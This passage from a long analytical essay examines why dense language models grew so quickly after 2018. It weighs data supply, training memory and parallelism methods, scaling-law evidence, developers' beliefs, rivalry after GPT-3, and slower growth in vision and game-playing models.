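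GPT-3's training data shows how far the shortage of text had eased. Its largest source was filtered Common Crawl, which had 410 billion tokens. OpenAI drew 60% of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens from it, or 180 billion, leaving more than half of that text unused. OpenAI used Wikipedia's 3 billion tokens about three times each because it wanted more of the text it considered good.

However, large companies had plenty of text before 2018. In January 2017, Google described mixture-of-experts LSTMs trained on up to 100 billion words of news, about 30 times as many as in BERT's collection. Paired examples were not always scarce either. In *GPipe*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) trained a translation model with 6 billion parameters on 25 billion examples covering 103 languages. It translated better than separate 350-million-parameter models, each built for one pair of languages. Going from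 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters helped most for the languages with the most data, as the formula above predicts.

So a lack of text can't explain why Google had no dense language model of several billion parameters in 2017. It better explains why academic groups had none, since they mostly worked with public collections. For Google and other large companies, the change in 2018 was that training a model to predict text turned out to help with many other tasks, which gave them more reason to pay for that training.

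### Adlam's observation

The machine-learning researcher Ben Adlam noticed that model size and training data have grown roughly in proportion over the history of the field. His plot, *SOTA models over time*, shows the parameters and amount of training data for systems in Epoch AI's 2021 survey, both on logarithmic scales. Maloney and colleagues report in a footnote that the slope of the fitted line is extremely close to one, which means that models with ten times the parameters had about ten times the data.

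Maloney and colleagues took this as strong evidence that skilled practitioners had always enlarged models and datasets together, and suggested why that might be best. They studied a simplified model that computes a fixed set of random features from each example and learns only how to weight them. On data with the right statistical structure, each new example reveals roughly one more pattern, and the model needs one more parameter to represent it. Any excess of examples over parameters, or of parameters over examples, is wasted. They cautioned that this may not apply to networks that learn their own features, as language models do.

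The slope doesn't show whether larger datasets led to larger models or the reverse. A developer with a fixed dataset might choose the largest model the data can support, which would make data the cause. Image classification long worked this way, with about 1.3 million labelled pictures in its standard collection. A developer who wants a larger model might instead collect more text. OpenAI built WebText and GPT-3's mixture for its own models, so it probably wanted a larger model first. Growing budgets could also have increased both dataset and model size.

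The statistical evidence is also weaker than a slope of one suggests. Almost everything about computing grew by many orders of magnitude over six decades, and any two such quantities will line up on a logarithmic plot. The slope depends on which quantity the line is fitted to predict. The slope for predicting data from size and the slope for predicting size from data multiply to R², so both can be one only if the fit is perfect. With an R² of 0.8, for example, a slope of one in one direction would be 0.8 in the other. The unit of data also varies, since a "data point" can be a word, a picture or a position in a game.

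The relationship between model size and amount of text roughly holds for OpenAI's models from 2018 to 2020. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, the number of parameters rose about 1,500-fold and the collection of text grew about 500-fold. The relationship then failed for nearly two years. Developers enlarged their models but kept training them on about 300 billion tokens, so more text can't have driven that growth.

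### How much memory training takes

Training a model takes much more memory than using it afterwards. In *ZeRO* (2019), Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues at Microsoft counted what a chip must store for each parameter under Adam, the most common training algorithm for large transformers. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the adjustments recently calculated for it and one of their squares, and uses both to set how much to change the parameter.

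| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter, in 16-bit form for fast calculation | 2 |
| Its gradient (the direction and strength of the next adjustment) | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the parameter, so that small adjustments don't get lost in rounding | 4 |
| Running average of gradients | 4 |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, a chip with 32 GB of memory holds 2 billion parameters. The practical limit was lower because training also has to store activations, the intermediate results used again in the backward pass through the network. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters take 24 GB, and the activations for 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens take another 60 GB. A developer can discard most activations and recalculate them when needed, which cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third. Even so, Rajbhandari and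 colleagues report that ordinary training software ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on a 32 GB chip.

Memory therefore did little to limit the models of early 2018. GPT-1 needed only about 1.9 GB for its parameters and their training state. BERT's larger version needed 5.4 GB and may have been closer to a real limit. Huang and colleagues could fit a transformer of just 282 million parameters on one of Google's 16 GB chips, or 786 million when they recalculated activations instead of storing them. GPT-2, released in February 2019, was the first record-setting dense model to need as much memory as the best single chips had.

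GPT-3 was far too large for one chip. Its 175 billion parameters need 2,800 GB, or about 88 chips of 32 GB, before counting any activations. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated that training GPT-3 would take 288 years on a single V100, NVIDIA's leading chip of the time. Even 88 of them would take more than three years. Finishing in a month would take about 3,500 chips, which together have 40 times the memory that the model required. But the obstacle was that the usual way of training on many chips could not pool their memory.

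### Ways to divide a model among chips

The usual way to train a model across many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text, then all the chips average their gradients and make the same adjustment to their copies. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs, so it doesn't help when a model is too large for one chip.

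Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. If the chips processed each batch of text whole, only one would work at a time. In *GPipe*, published by Google in November 2018, Huang and colleagues cut each batch into smaller pieces, so that the first chip can start on a new piece while the second handles the previous one. With K chips and M pieces, the chips are idle for a fraction (K − 1)/(M + K − 1) of the time. Four chips are idle 75% of the time with one piece, but only 16% with 16 pieces. Chips exchange data only where one group of layers ends and the next begins, so the method works even over slow connections. Huang and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter translation model on 16 chips. To test capacity, they fitted an 83.9-billion-parameter transformer on 128 chips.

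Tensor parallelism divides the layers themselves. Part of each transformer layer multiplies its input X by a table A, applies a simple nonlinear function f to every number, and multiplies the result by a second table B. Suppose two chips share the work:

1. Each chip takes half the columns of A and computes its own half of f(XA). It needs nothing from the other chip.
2. Each chip multiplies its half by the matching rows of B, which gives a partial result of full size.
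3. The chips add their partial results together.

Cutting A by rows instead would force the chips to add their results before applying f, because f(a + b) is not f(a) + f(b). Shoeybi and colleagues chose cuts that needed only two exchanges between chips per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, and implemented them with a few small additions to existing software. They split every layer across 8 chips and ran 64 copies of the model side by side. This trained the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM on 512 chips at 76% of the speed that perfect scaling would give.

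Google had a more general tool, *Mesh-TensorFlow*, ten months earlier. A programmer names each dimension of every table in a model and states which ones to split over a grid of chips. Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used it to train a language model of 4.9 billion parameters in 13 hours on 512 processor cores. They trained the model on the One Billion Word Benchmark, the same text as ELMo, and it reached a perplexity of 24 on that benchmark. Google later trained T5 with the same software.

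Tensor parallelism suits the transformer much better than the LSTM. Chips that share a transformer layer exchange results only a few times per passage, however long the passage is. Chips that share an LSTM layer would have to exchange results at every token, which is over 1,000 times for a passage of 1,024 tokens. Pipeline parallelism would have worked for either, but only if the model had enough layers to divide among the chips.

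Optimiser sharding, the method of *ZeRO*, removes the duplication in data parallelism. If 64 chips train copies of one model, all 64 store the same running averages. Rajbhandari and colleagues made each chip responsible for one 64th of them. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters, this cuts the memory per chip from 120 GB to 31.4 GB. Dividing the gradients as well cuts it to 16.6 GB without adding communication. Dividing the parameters too cuts it to 1.9 GB, but the chips must then send one another 50% more data. With the first two steps, developers could train models of up to 13 billion parameters without splitting any layers, which helped researchers who didn't want to rewrite their models. Microsoft used ZeRO to train the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG.

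By 2021 developers were combining these methods. Narayanan and colleagues used tensor parallelism inside each server, where connections are fast, and pipeline parallelism between servers. For Megatron-Turing NLG, NVIDIA split each layer across 8 chips and the sequence of layers across 35 such groups, so one copy of the model used 280 chips.

| System | What it divides | Largest model trained with it at the time | Largest model in a test of capacity or speed |
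|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe (2018) | Sequence of layers | 6 billion | 83.9 billion |
| Mesh-TensorFlow (2018) | Tables within layers | 4.9 billion | None larger |
| Megatron-LM (2019) | Tables within layers | 8.3 billion | None larger |
| ZeRO (2019, later revised) | Training state | 17 billion | 170 billion, with tensor parallelism |
| Narayanan and colleagues (2021) | Layers, tables and text | None trained in full | 1 trillion |

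The trillion-parameter test ran on 3,072 chips at 52% of their theoretical speed. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that full training would take about three months.

### Whether the step between machines produced the parameter gap

The limits of these methods may explain why so few notable models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues proposed that training gets suddenly harder once a model no longer fits in one server, a machine with 8 or 16 chips. Narayanan and colleagues put the limit of tensor parallelism alone at about 20 billion parameters on a server with eight 80 GB chips. Beyond that, the chips have to exchange results over slower connections between servers, and each may get a piece of the calculation too small to keep it busy. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran Megatron-LM's software on a model of 40 billion parameters across two servers, the chips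 worked at less than 5% of their top speed.

A developer who wants to go past 20 billion parameters has to rewrite software and hire people who know how to do it. This costs about the same for a model with 30 billion parameters as for one with 200 billion, so a developer who pays for it may as well build a much larger model. That would leave very few models just above 20 billion parameters.

Villalobos and colleagues were confident that the threshold exists but unsure whether its effect is large enough to matter. They asked people who had trained such models, and nobody explicitly named it as a major factor in choosing a size. EleutherAI said it stopped at 20 billion parameters so that people could run the finished model on a single chip. Running a model takes only 2 bytes per parameter, so GPT-NeoX-20B needs about 40 GB. But this can't explain model sizes in general, because Meta also released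 OPT-175B to give more people access to large models, and running it took 16 chips.

The hardware behind the larger models raises another doubt. Five of the 14 language and multimodal systems that Villalobos and colleagues list above the gap came from Google or DeepMind and were trained on Google's chips. Google connects hundreds of these chips directly in a grid, as in the Mesh-TensorFlow experiments, so there isn't the same sharp step from one server to two. Yet Google's main models also skipped the range. The limit should also have moved with chip memory. Eight 32 GB chips hold 40% as much as eight 80 GB chips, which would put the step near 8 billion parameters on the older machines. Turing-NLG was already twice that size before the gap opened.

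There is less support for Derek Jones's original suggestion that the largest models needed custom-built computers. Villalobos and colleagues found that most systems on both sides of the gap were trained on chips that anyone could rent. They considered the wish to beat GPT-3 the best-supported explanation, but thought the cost of moving to many servers probably played some part.

### Did the software cause the growth?

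*ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), a later paper from the same Microsoft project, makes the strongest claim for software. It notes that the largest dense models had grown more than 1,000-fold in three years, while the memory of a leading chip had grown only fivefold, from 16 GB to 80 GB. It concludes that the growth depended mainly on new ways of combining the memory of many chips.

The comparison somewhat overstates the case. ELMo used only a small part of a chip's memory, so models could grow about 15-fold, from 94 million parameters to 1.4 billion, before anyone had to split them among chips. That is 1.2 of the 3.3 orders of magnitude between ELMo and GPT-3. The remaining 2.1 came from models much larger than GPT-2, which had to be split. No likely improvement in single chips would have made splitting unnecessary.

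Software for training across many chips is unlikely to have triggered the growth, because its developers already wanted larger models. Huang and colleagues opened their paper by saying that larger networks were known to work better in several fields, and presented GPipe as a response to growing demand. They showed it on translation and image classification, so they were not reacting only to the success of GPT-1 and BERT. Shoeybi and colleagues wrote that progress in pretraining had "necessitated" new hardware and software.

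The timing also suggests that something other than memory kept language models small in the year and a half before GPT-3. Google could already fit a transformer of 83.9 billion parameters in memory in November 2018, yet no published dense language model exceeded 17 billion parameters until GPT-3. Fitting a model in memory is much easier than training it to completion. Rajbhandari and colleagues noted that even if a trillion-parameter model fitted, training it could take over a year on the clusters of the time.

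Software may have sped up the growth once it was under way, because NVIDIA and Microsoft published their code and later developers could start from working tools instead of doing most of the engineering themselves. But the growth probably didn't depend on any single tool. Between November 2018 and October 2019, teams at Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft released four different ways to train models too large for one chip's memory, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 with its own combination of splitting the model within and between layers.

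## Belief in the returns to scale, and rivalry after GPT-3

By the end of 2018, Google had the architecture, text, chips and software to build a much larger dense language model than any published before GPT-3. Perhaps developers had the means but didn't believe such a model was worth the effort.

For this to explain the growth after 2018, four things have to be true:

1. Larger language models would already have performed better before 2018.
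2. Developers could have afforded them but didn't build them.
3. Developers then came to believe that larger models were worth their cost.
4. Models grew because of that change of mind.

### Returns to scale in 2017

In December 2017, six months before GPT-1, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu measured how error falls as networks get more training data (*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They used about 50 years of processor time. For each task, they cut a dataset into portions, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that did best on each. None of their networks was a transformer.

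They trained LSTMs to predict words on up to 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark, or roughly 300 million words. The loss followed a power law:

L ∝ D^(−0.066)

The LSTM's loss fell in proportion to D^(−0.066), where D is the amount of training text, so ten times as much text lowered the loss by 14%. Recurrent highway networks, which have a different internal structure from LSTMs, improved at almost exactly the same rate. Doubling the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made its predictions about 1.5% worse but didn't change the exponent. For models that predict one character at a time, the exponent was about −0.094. The best size for a word model grew in proportion to D^0.69, so ten times as much text needed about five times as many parameters.

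LSTMs therefore did improve with size before 2018, as long as the amount of text grew too. Hestness and colleagues also pointed to older evidence from 2001, when Michele Banko and Eric Brill tested programs that choose between easily confused words on up to a billion words of text. The programs' errors also seemed to follow a power law.

The Baidu experiments covered a limited range. Large models were harder to train on the largest portions of the data, and their loss rose above the line until the researchers retuned them. The largest portion was also only about a thousandth the size of GPT-3's training text, so the results can't show that an LSTM with 10 billion parameters would have stayed on the line.

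### Why the results had little visible effect

Hestness and colleagues wrote that it was "widely believed" that more data and larger models improve accuracy. They measured by how much, and the results for language were discouraging.

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | −0.066 | 14% | About 36,000x |
| Predicting characters | −0.094 | 19% | About 1,600x |
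| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | About 225x |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | About 10x |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% | About 9x |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents. They compare different kinds of error, and part of a language model's loss is unavoidable, so it might be impossible to halve that loss with any amount of data. Still, a company that read these results in 2017 would have had more reason to collect speech recordings than to enlarge a language model. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need much more data to improve significantly.

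A developer who extended their word-model results to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, a thousand times as much text, could have expected to need a model about 120 times as large and to lower the loss by about 37%. The results did not show that a model with a lower loss would be able to translate or answer questions without training for those tasks, an ability that later made large models attractive.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better architectures seemed to lower the whole curve without changing its slope. They suggested that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and enlarge the best one later, which could have led to smaller experiments. Their own largest models often ran out of chip memory, and their longest runs took six weeks.

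### Affordable but unused

The second premise holds for transformers but is doubtful for LSTMs. Matching GPT-3 with an LSTM might have cost $30 million or $1.6 billion, depending on which estimate of the transformer's advantage is right. Only the lower figure was comparable to what companies had already spent on game-playing programs.

GPT-3 may have cost more than the usually quoted $4.6 million. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million), and that the total with failed attempts and experiments was $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). He and his colleagues later estimated about $4 million, using a narrower measure of cost. At $49 million, GPT-3 would have used about a tenth of OpenAI's $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Google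 could have afforded this more easily than OpenAI.

Cottier studied nine models similar to GPT-3 and concluded that Google and DeepMind could already easily have supplied the computing power, data and engineering skill. He thought the two companies were held back by not knowing how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. This is partly an argument by elimination, so it is hard to tell from it whether a laboratory doubted the value of large language models or had other priorities.

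### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI published its first experiments on model size in February 2019, in its GPT-2 report, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four transformers on the same web text and tested them without further training. The smallest was the size of GPT-1, and the second smallest was the size of the larger version of BERT.

| Parameters | LAMBADA: correct last word of a passage | Children's Book Test: correct missing noun | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles |
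|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% | 22.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 93.3% | 17.5 |

Radford and colleagues described the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of model size adds about the same amount. This overstates the improvement on some of the tests. The gains on LAMBADA shrank even after allowing for the smaller increases in model size, and the largest model did no better than the next largest at filling in common nouns. But perplexity kept falling, and all four models still underfitted the text, meaning they had not learned all they could from it.

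OpenAI had these results before it built a much larger model, so they help distinguish learning about the returns to scale from racing against rivals. The results also covered performance on useful tasks, not only loss. Radford and colleagues speculated that a language model "with sufficient capacity" would learn to perform tasks from the examples that occur in ordinary text. However, the four models covered only a 13-fold range of sizes, and GPT-3 would be more than 100 times as large as the largest.

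In March 2019, OpenAI, until then a pure nonprofit, created a company under its control that could take money from investors. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in July. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) attributed the restructuring to OpenAI's belief in scale. DeepMind could rely on Google's money, but OpenAI had to raise its own if it wanted to train very large models.

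The order of events fits this reading, since the experiments on size came before the money. But OpenAI was also training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and another to control a robot hand, and both needed a lot of compute too. The restructuring is therefore better evidence of a general belief in scale than of a plan for language models.

The general idea had supporters elsewhere. Also in March 2019, Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that general methods that use growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because he thought his colleagues still resisted it. He included no measurements and gave no reason to prefer language over other fields.

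Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published their scaling laws in January 2020. By then OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-3. The Rethink Priorities study estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, in about January. If that estimate is right, OpenAI chose the model's size before Microsoft announced Turing-NLG in February, so the tenfold step between the two models can't have been an attempt to beat Microsoft's record. OpenAI could still have been responding to NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, which appeared in September 2019.

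### How other developers reacted

Gwern wrote that researchers showed remarkably little interest in GPT-3 when the paper appeared, and that the public noticed only after OpenAI let some people try the model. Even Gwern, who strongly supported scaling, had expected the returns to scale to fade. The results of Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG and Google's T5 had suggested that it might be hard to justify going much beyond 100 billion parameters. So the evidence in early 2020 didn't make GPT-3's success obvious, even to a reader who knew the scaling laws and wanted them to be true.

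On 26 October 2020, about five months after GPT-3's release, Gwern noted that no other model had passed even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters, leaving aside mixture-of-experts models such as Google's GShard. Gwern's explanation was that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people but didn't share OpenAI's belief in the returns to scale. According to Gwern, DeepMind expected to build intelligence one component at a time and would enlarge a design only after finding the right one.

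The published record was misleading, however. DeepMind had produced Gopher by December 2020, according to the Rethink Priorities study, but published it only a year later. A model of Gopher's size takes months to prepare and train, so DeepMind had almost certainly committed to one by the time Gwern wrote that it lacked the conviction to do so. Gwern also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, but in a note added to the essay in October 2025, the answer to whether it would is "Roughly, yes".

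People had therefore believed for years that larger models did better, so that belief can't be what changed around 2018. Far fewer believed that the improvement would continue through another hundredfold increase in size and that it justified spending millions of dollars on one language model. OpenAI acted on this stronger belief in 2019, and DeepMind had adopted it by late 2020.

### Later accounts from OpenAI

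People who worked at OpenAI have described the change as one of conviction. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, as saying that the ideas already existed and that the field lacked data, compute and the "conviction" that they would work together. Sutskever had a personal interest in this account, which gives most of the credit to those who had the conviction. He also listed *supervised* data, meaning data labelled by people, among the missing ingredients. That fits the 2012 image classifiers he had worked on better than GPT-3, which learned from unlabelled text.

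Greg Brockman, another co-founder, remembered more doubt. He said the Dota 2 team kept expecting progress to stall as it added compute, but it never did. His account sounds more like learning from experiments than acting on a firm prior belief.

Documents from the time are more reliable than either recollection. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report, had led the 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser built at Baidu. That paper reported how the program's errors fell as its training data grew, a pattern that Hestness and colleagues later identified as a power law. Amodei had thus seen steady returns to scale three years before GPT-2, though only in speech and only from more data, since the network stayed at 68 million parameters. The GPT-2 report's speculation about capacity likewise records what Alec Radford and Sutskever expected of large language models before GPT-3 existed.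 Both papers show what a few people at OpenAI thought, but they offer little evidence of why other laboratories chose differently.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

The wider field was much less convinced. In May and June 2022, after the release of PaLM, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It reported answers from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a statement, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

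One statement in the survey was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, given any compute and data that could exist this century, would solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. A large majority disagreed, but respondents had expected far more agreement. They most often chose better ways of defining problems and tasks as the source of the most influential advances of the next ten years, but had expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular choice.

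The statement was extreme, so respondents could reject it and still believe that a model of 500 billion parameters was well worth building. Narrow majorities saw recent work on large models as significant progress towards artificial general intelligence. The survey took place only once, so it doesn't measure how opinions had changed since 2018.

Model size had already grown more than a thousandfold by 2022, while most of the field still doubted that scale would be enough. The survey therefore counts against the idea that models grew because the field as a whole changed its mind. About 73% of the respondents worked in universities and only 22% in industry. The growth depended on a few companies with large budgets, whose leaders didn't need the rest of the field to agree.

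The growth itself may have led people to overestimate how common belief in the returns to scale was. A few very large models received most of the attention, which could easily have made their builders' opinions seem more common than they were.

### Setting records after GPT-3

Rivalry could have kept models large after GPT-3. Villalobos and colleagues used this idea to explain the gap in model sizes between 20 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier dense language model, and its performance showed that returns to scale still held at that size. Anyone who wanted to generate better text had to build a model at least as large or find a new method. A model with 40 billion parameters would have been expensive and probably still generated worse text than GPT-3. Developers with other aims could stay below 20 billion.

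The models on either side of the gap fit this account. Most of those above it set a record for generating text in English or Chinese. Of the 15 models that Villalobos and colleagues list below it, only Turing-NLG, which came out before GPT-3, is included for setting a record in general English text generation. The others include systems for speech recognition, Arabic and Japanese text, and computer code, as well as tests of new training methods.

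But the list would probably omit a 40-billion-parameter model that was built to beat GPT-3 but didn't, which makes competition look more closely tied to size than it may have been.

They also considered whether the gap simply separates rich laboratories from poor ones, but Google, DeepMind and Microsoft all produced notable models below it. A shortage of money in universities can't explain why the richest companies had no main models inside the gap.

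Under the record-setting explanation, a sudden jump in size forces later competitors to match it, so a gap should follow every large jump. Villalobos and colleagues found about four tenfold jumps in the history of language models, two of them after 2010. Contrary to the prediction, no gap followed the jump made by the large version of Word2Vec in 2014. They suggested that GPT-3 was different because scaling laws had become more important by 2020 and because its jump in size came with a large jump in cost.

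Few people would have thought that Word2Vec succeeded because of the size of its lookup table, so a competitor had no reason to build an equally large one. Rivalry over size therefore seems to require that developers, or at least the people they want to impress, believe size matters. Adding this requirement makes the explanation consistent with the Word2Vec case, but it also means that rivalry can't fully replace belief as a cause. GPT-3 is the only jump that meets the added conditions, so there is no other case on which to test the revised explanation.

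### How GPT-3-like models spread

The Rethink Priorities study looked at who built models like GPT-3 and what slowed them down. It counted dense models that predict the next token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Cottier was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, only companies with an AI research focus and more than $10 million had built one, either alone or with a university or state institution.

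For most developers, access to compute was the main obstacle, followed by finding people who knew how to train large models. Data was a smaller problem. Cottier put the cost of producing GPT-3's unprocessed text at $270,000 to $1.3 million, and thought total compute costs were about 31 times as high. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped developers most, followed by compute from sponsors and the release of free software for training large models.

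That ranking supports the premise that developers built larger models once they believed size would improve performance. Google and DeepMind had the other resources needed, so for them the news that the method worked may have been the most valuable thing OpenAI published. But most of Cottier's figures are estimates or best guesses, and he considered only nine models. He also studied how the method spread after GPT-3, so publicity about GPT-3 can't explain why OpenAI built it.

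Following OpenAI also became much cheaper:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta built OPT-175B specifically to replicate GPT-3. Its newer chips could be up to six times as efficient, and its engineers could work from published methods and software. Even so, it took two years for anyone to complete and publish a deliberate replication. EleutherAI also tried, but stopped at 20 billion parameters. If wanting to copy GPT-3 had been enough, more copies should have appeared sooner.

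### Size as a mark of prestige

Some choices of model size are hard to explain by performance. AI21 Labs gave Jurassic-1 178 billion parameters, 1.7% more than GPT-3. Under the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the extra parameters would cut the part of the loss due to limited size by only about 0.6%. Being so close in size made the two models easy to compare, and the small increase let AI21 Labs say its model was larger.

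Mixture-of-experts models are another example. WuDao 2.0 had 9% more parameters than Google's Switch Transformer, the previous record holder. According to *Trillions of Parameters*, smaller models, with at most hundreds of billions of parameters, still dominated the rankings for language tasks. The same review repeated a rumour that GPT-3's successor would have 100 trillion parameters. Outsiders had evidently come to treat the parameter count as a measure of progress.

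The sizes of the largest dense models from GPT-3 to PaLM are only weak evidence of racing, because all of these models were smaller than the Kaplan rule recommended. Developers who trusted the best published advice had good reason to build models this large or larger, even if they didn't care about prestige.

Rivalry may have affected the size of developers' budgets more than how they divided them. Villalobos and colleagues predicted that one rich developer could change the field by suddenly training a much larger model. Other rich developers would have to spend more to stay competitive, while poorer ones would give up on the same tasks. But Gopher's timing doesn't show whether DeepMind trained it because it feared falling behind or because GPT-3 had shown that such models worked.

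### Whether the transformer changed the facts

Developers may have changed their minds about scale because the transformer made it more worthwhile. An LSTM's loss fell so slowly with more text that a sensible company in 2017 might well have decided not to build a very large one. OpenAI's experiments in 2019 used transformers. If transformers gained more from size, OpenAI was responding reasonably to a better technology rather than correcting an old mistake.

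The Baidu results allow a rough check. The best LSTM's size grew in proportion to D^0.69, where D is the amount of training text. Training compute is proportional to size times text, so it grew as D^1.69. The LSTM's loss therefore fell in proportion to C^(−0.066/1.69), or about C^(−0.039), where C is compute. The GPT-3 paper's formula for transformers, which Gwern uses to estimate the loss of future models, has an exponent of −0.048. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 9% with the LSTM and 10% with the transformer.

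This seemingly small difference in exponents would make the transformer's advantage in compute grow about 1.7-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. That lies between the 2.4-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues found for text and the 1.5-fold growth that Droppo and Elibol found for speech. The calculation is approximate, since the two sets of experiments used different text and the Baidu researchers looked for the best model size for a given amount of text, not compute. It still supports the view that the transformer raised the returns to scale and so gave developers a better reason to believe in them.

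Gwern thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. Nobody has tested this at GPT-3's scale. Efficiency also matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to spend $5 million or several hundred times as much.

Developers who knew the same facts made very different choices, which a change in the facts can't explain. Google had the transformer before anyone else, and every laboratory could read the GPT-2 report in February 2019. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, Google's largest published dense language model was T5, with 11 billion parameters. OpenAI had a smaller budget than Google but built a model 16 times as large. The difference must have come from what each company believed or wanted.

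The transformer may therefore have made very large models worthwhile sooner or later, while a few people determined when they appeared and how large they were. In the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published the relevant papers, another developer would have taken about six months to discover the scaling laws or build a model with GPT-3's abilities, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement, and it covers only the case where OpenAI kept its results secret, not the case where it never built the model. If it is roughly right, OpenAI brought the growth forward by months. But another company might have chosen a different size for its first very large model, and the developers who later built models of 175, 176 and 178 billion parameters would then have had a different size to match.

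## Why vision and game-playing models did not grow at the same rate

The companies that built large language models also built vision models and game-playing models. They used the same kinds of chips for all three, and from 2020 many of their vision models were transformers too. If cheaper computing or richer companies had been enough to make language models grow, vision and game-playing models should have grown about as fast.

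### Growth by field

Villalobos and colleagues sorted their 238 systems into language, vision, games and a mixed category for fields with few systems, such as speech and drawing. Before 2018, model size grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year in every category. After 2018, language and the mixed category grew fastest, even excluding the very large models above the parameter gap. Vision grew at a moderate pace and games slowed down. Vision models grew by seven OOMs between 1950 and 2022. Language models had grown that much by 2018 and grew by another five OOMs in the next four years, counting mixture-of-experts models.

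Training compute differed much less between fields, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

| Field | Growth in training compute, 2009 to 2022 (OOMs per year) | Growth in size after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.7 (0.6 to 1.0) | Fast |
| Vision | 0.6 (0.5 to 0.7) | Moderate |
| Games | 0.8 (0.0 to 1.1) | Slower than before |
| Other | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.6) | Fast |

Compute for vision grew almost as fast as compute for language, so budget growth can't easily explain the difference in size. But these rates cover 13 years and could hide a change after 2018. By 2022 the trend line for language was also about 30 times as high as the one for vision.

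The figures for games are the least reliable because they come from only 13 systems. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among them and suggested that different games may follow different scaling laws. In its 2021 survey, Epoch AI judged by eye that game-playing models were growing about as fast as vision models, so the later slowdown may partly reflect which systems the researchers included.

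### The largest experiments moved between fields

In response to the 2021 survey, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, suggested that companies had realised around 2018 that language models would be the next big thing, because of the transformer, BERT or GPT-2, and had moved their largest experiments to language. Those experiments had been in vision from 2012 to 2015 and in games from 2015 to 2019. Game-playing programs use far more compute per parameter than language models do. The size of the largest models would therefore stall while games received the most compute and jump once language received the most, even if compute grew smoothly throughout.

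GPT-3 had roughly 3,700 times as many parameters as AlphaGo Zero but took only 1.5 times as much compute to train. AlphaGo Zero's network had about 47 million parameters, spread across 40 blocks, each with two layers of about 590,000. A company that moved a budget like AlphaGo Zero's from Go to language could build a far larger model without spending much more.

The comparison also shows that compute rose less smoothly than Shah assumed, since the largest training run barely grew between 2017 and 2020. Model size appears to stall during the years of large game experiments only on a chart that leaves out large vocabulary tables and inactive parameters. Google built its billion-parameter LSTMs and 137-billion-parameter MoE models in those years.

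Shah's account explains the leap in the largest models across all fields better than it explains why companies chose language. Companies could have moved their budgets because the transformer gave better returns, because pretraining succeeded, or because their beliefs changed. Shah wrote in the newsletter that it was "a bit shocking" how few people took the scaling hypothesis seriously, even after GPT-3. But companies could have seen language as the best place for their next large experiment without believing that scale alone would lead to general intelligence.

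He applied the same explanation to earlier breakthroughs. Game-playing models seemed to jump in size after DQN, DeepMind's program for Atari video games, though there were few systems to judge by. Vision models did not jump in size after AlexNet made deep neural networks popular in 2012. So a breakthrough that convinces researchers is not always enough to make models grow faster.

### Why AlphaZero needed so much compute for its size

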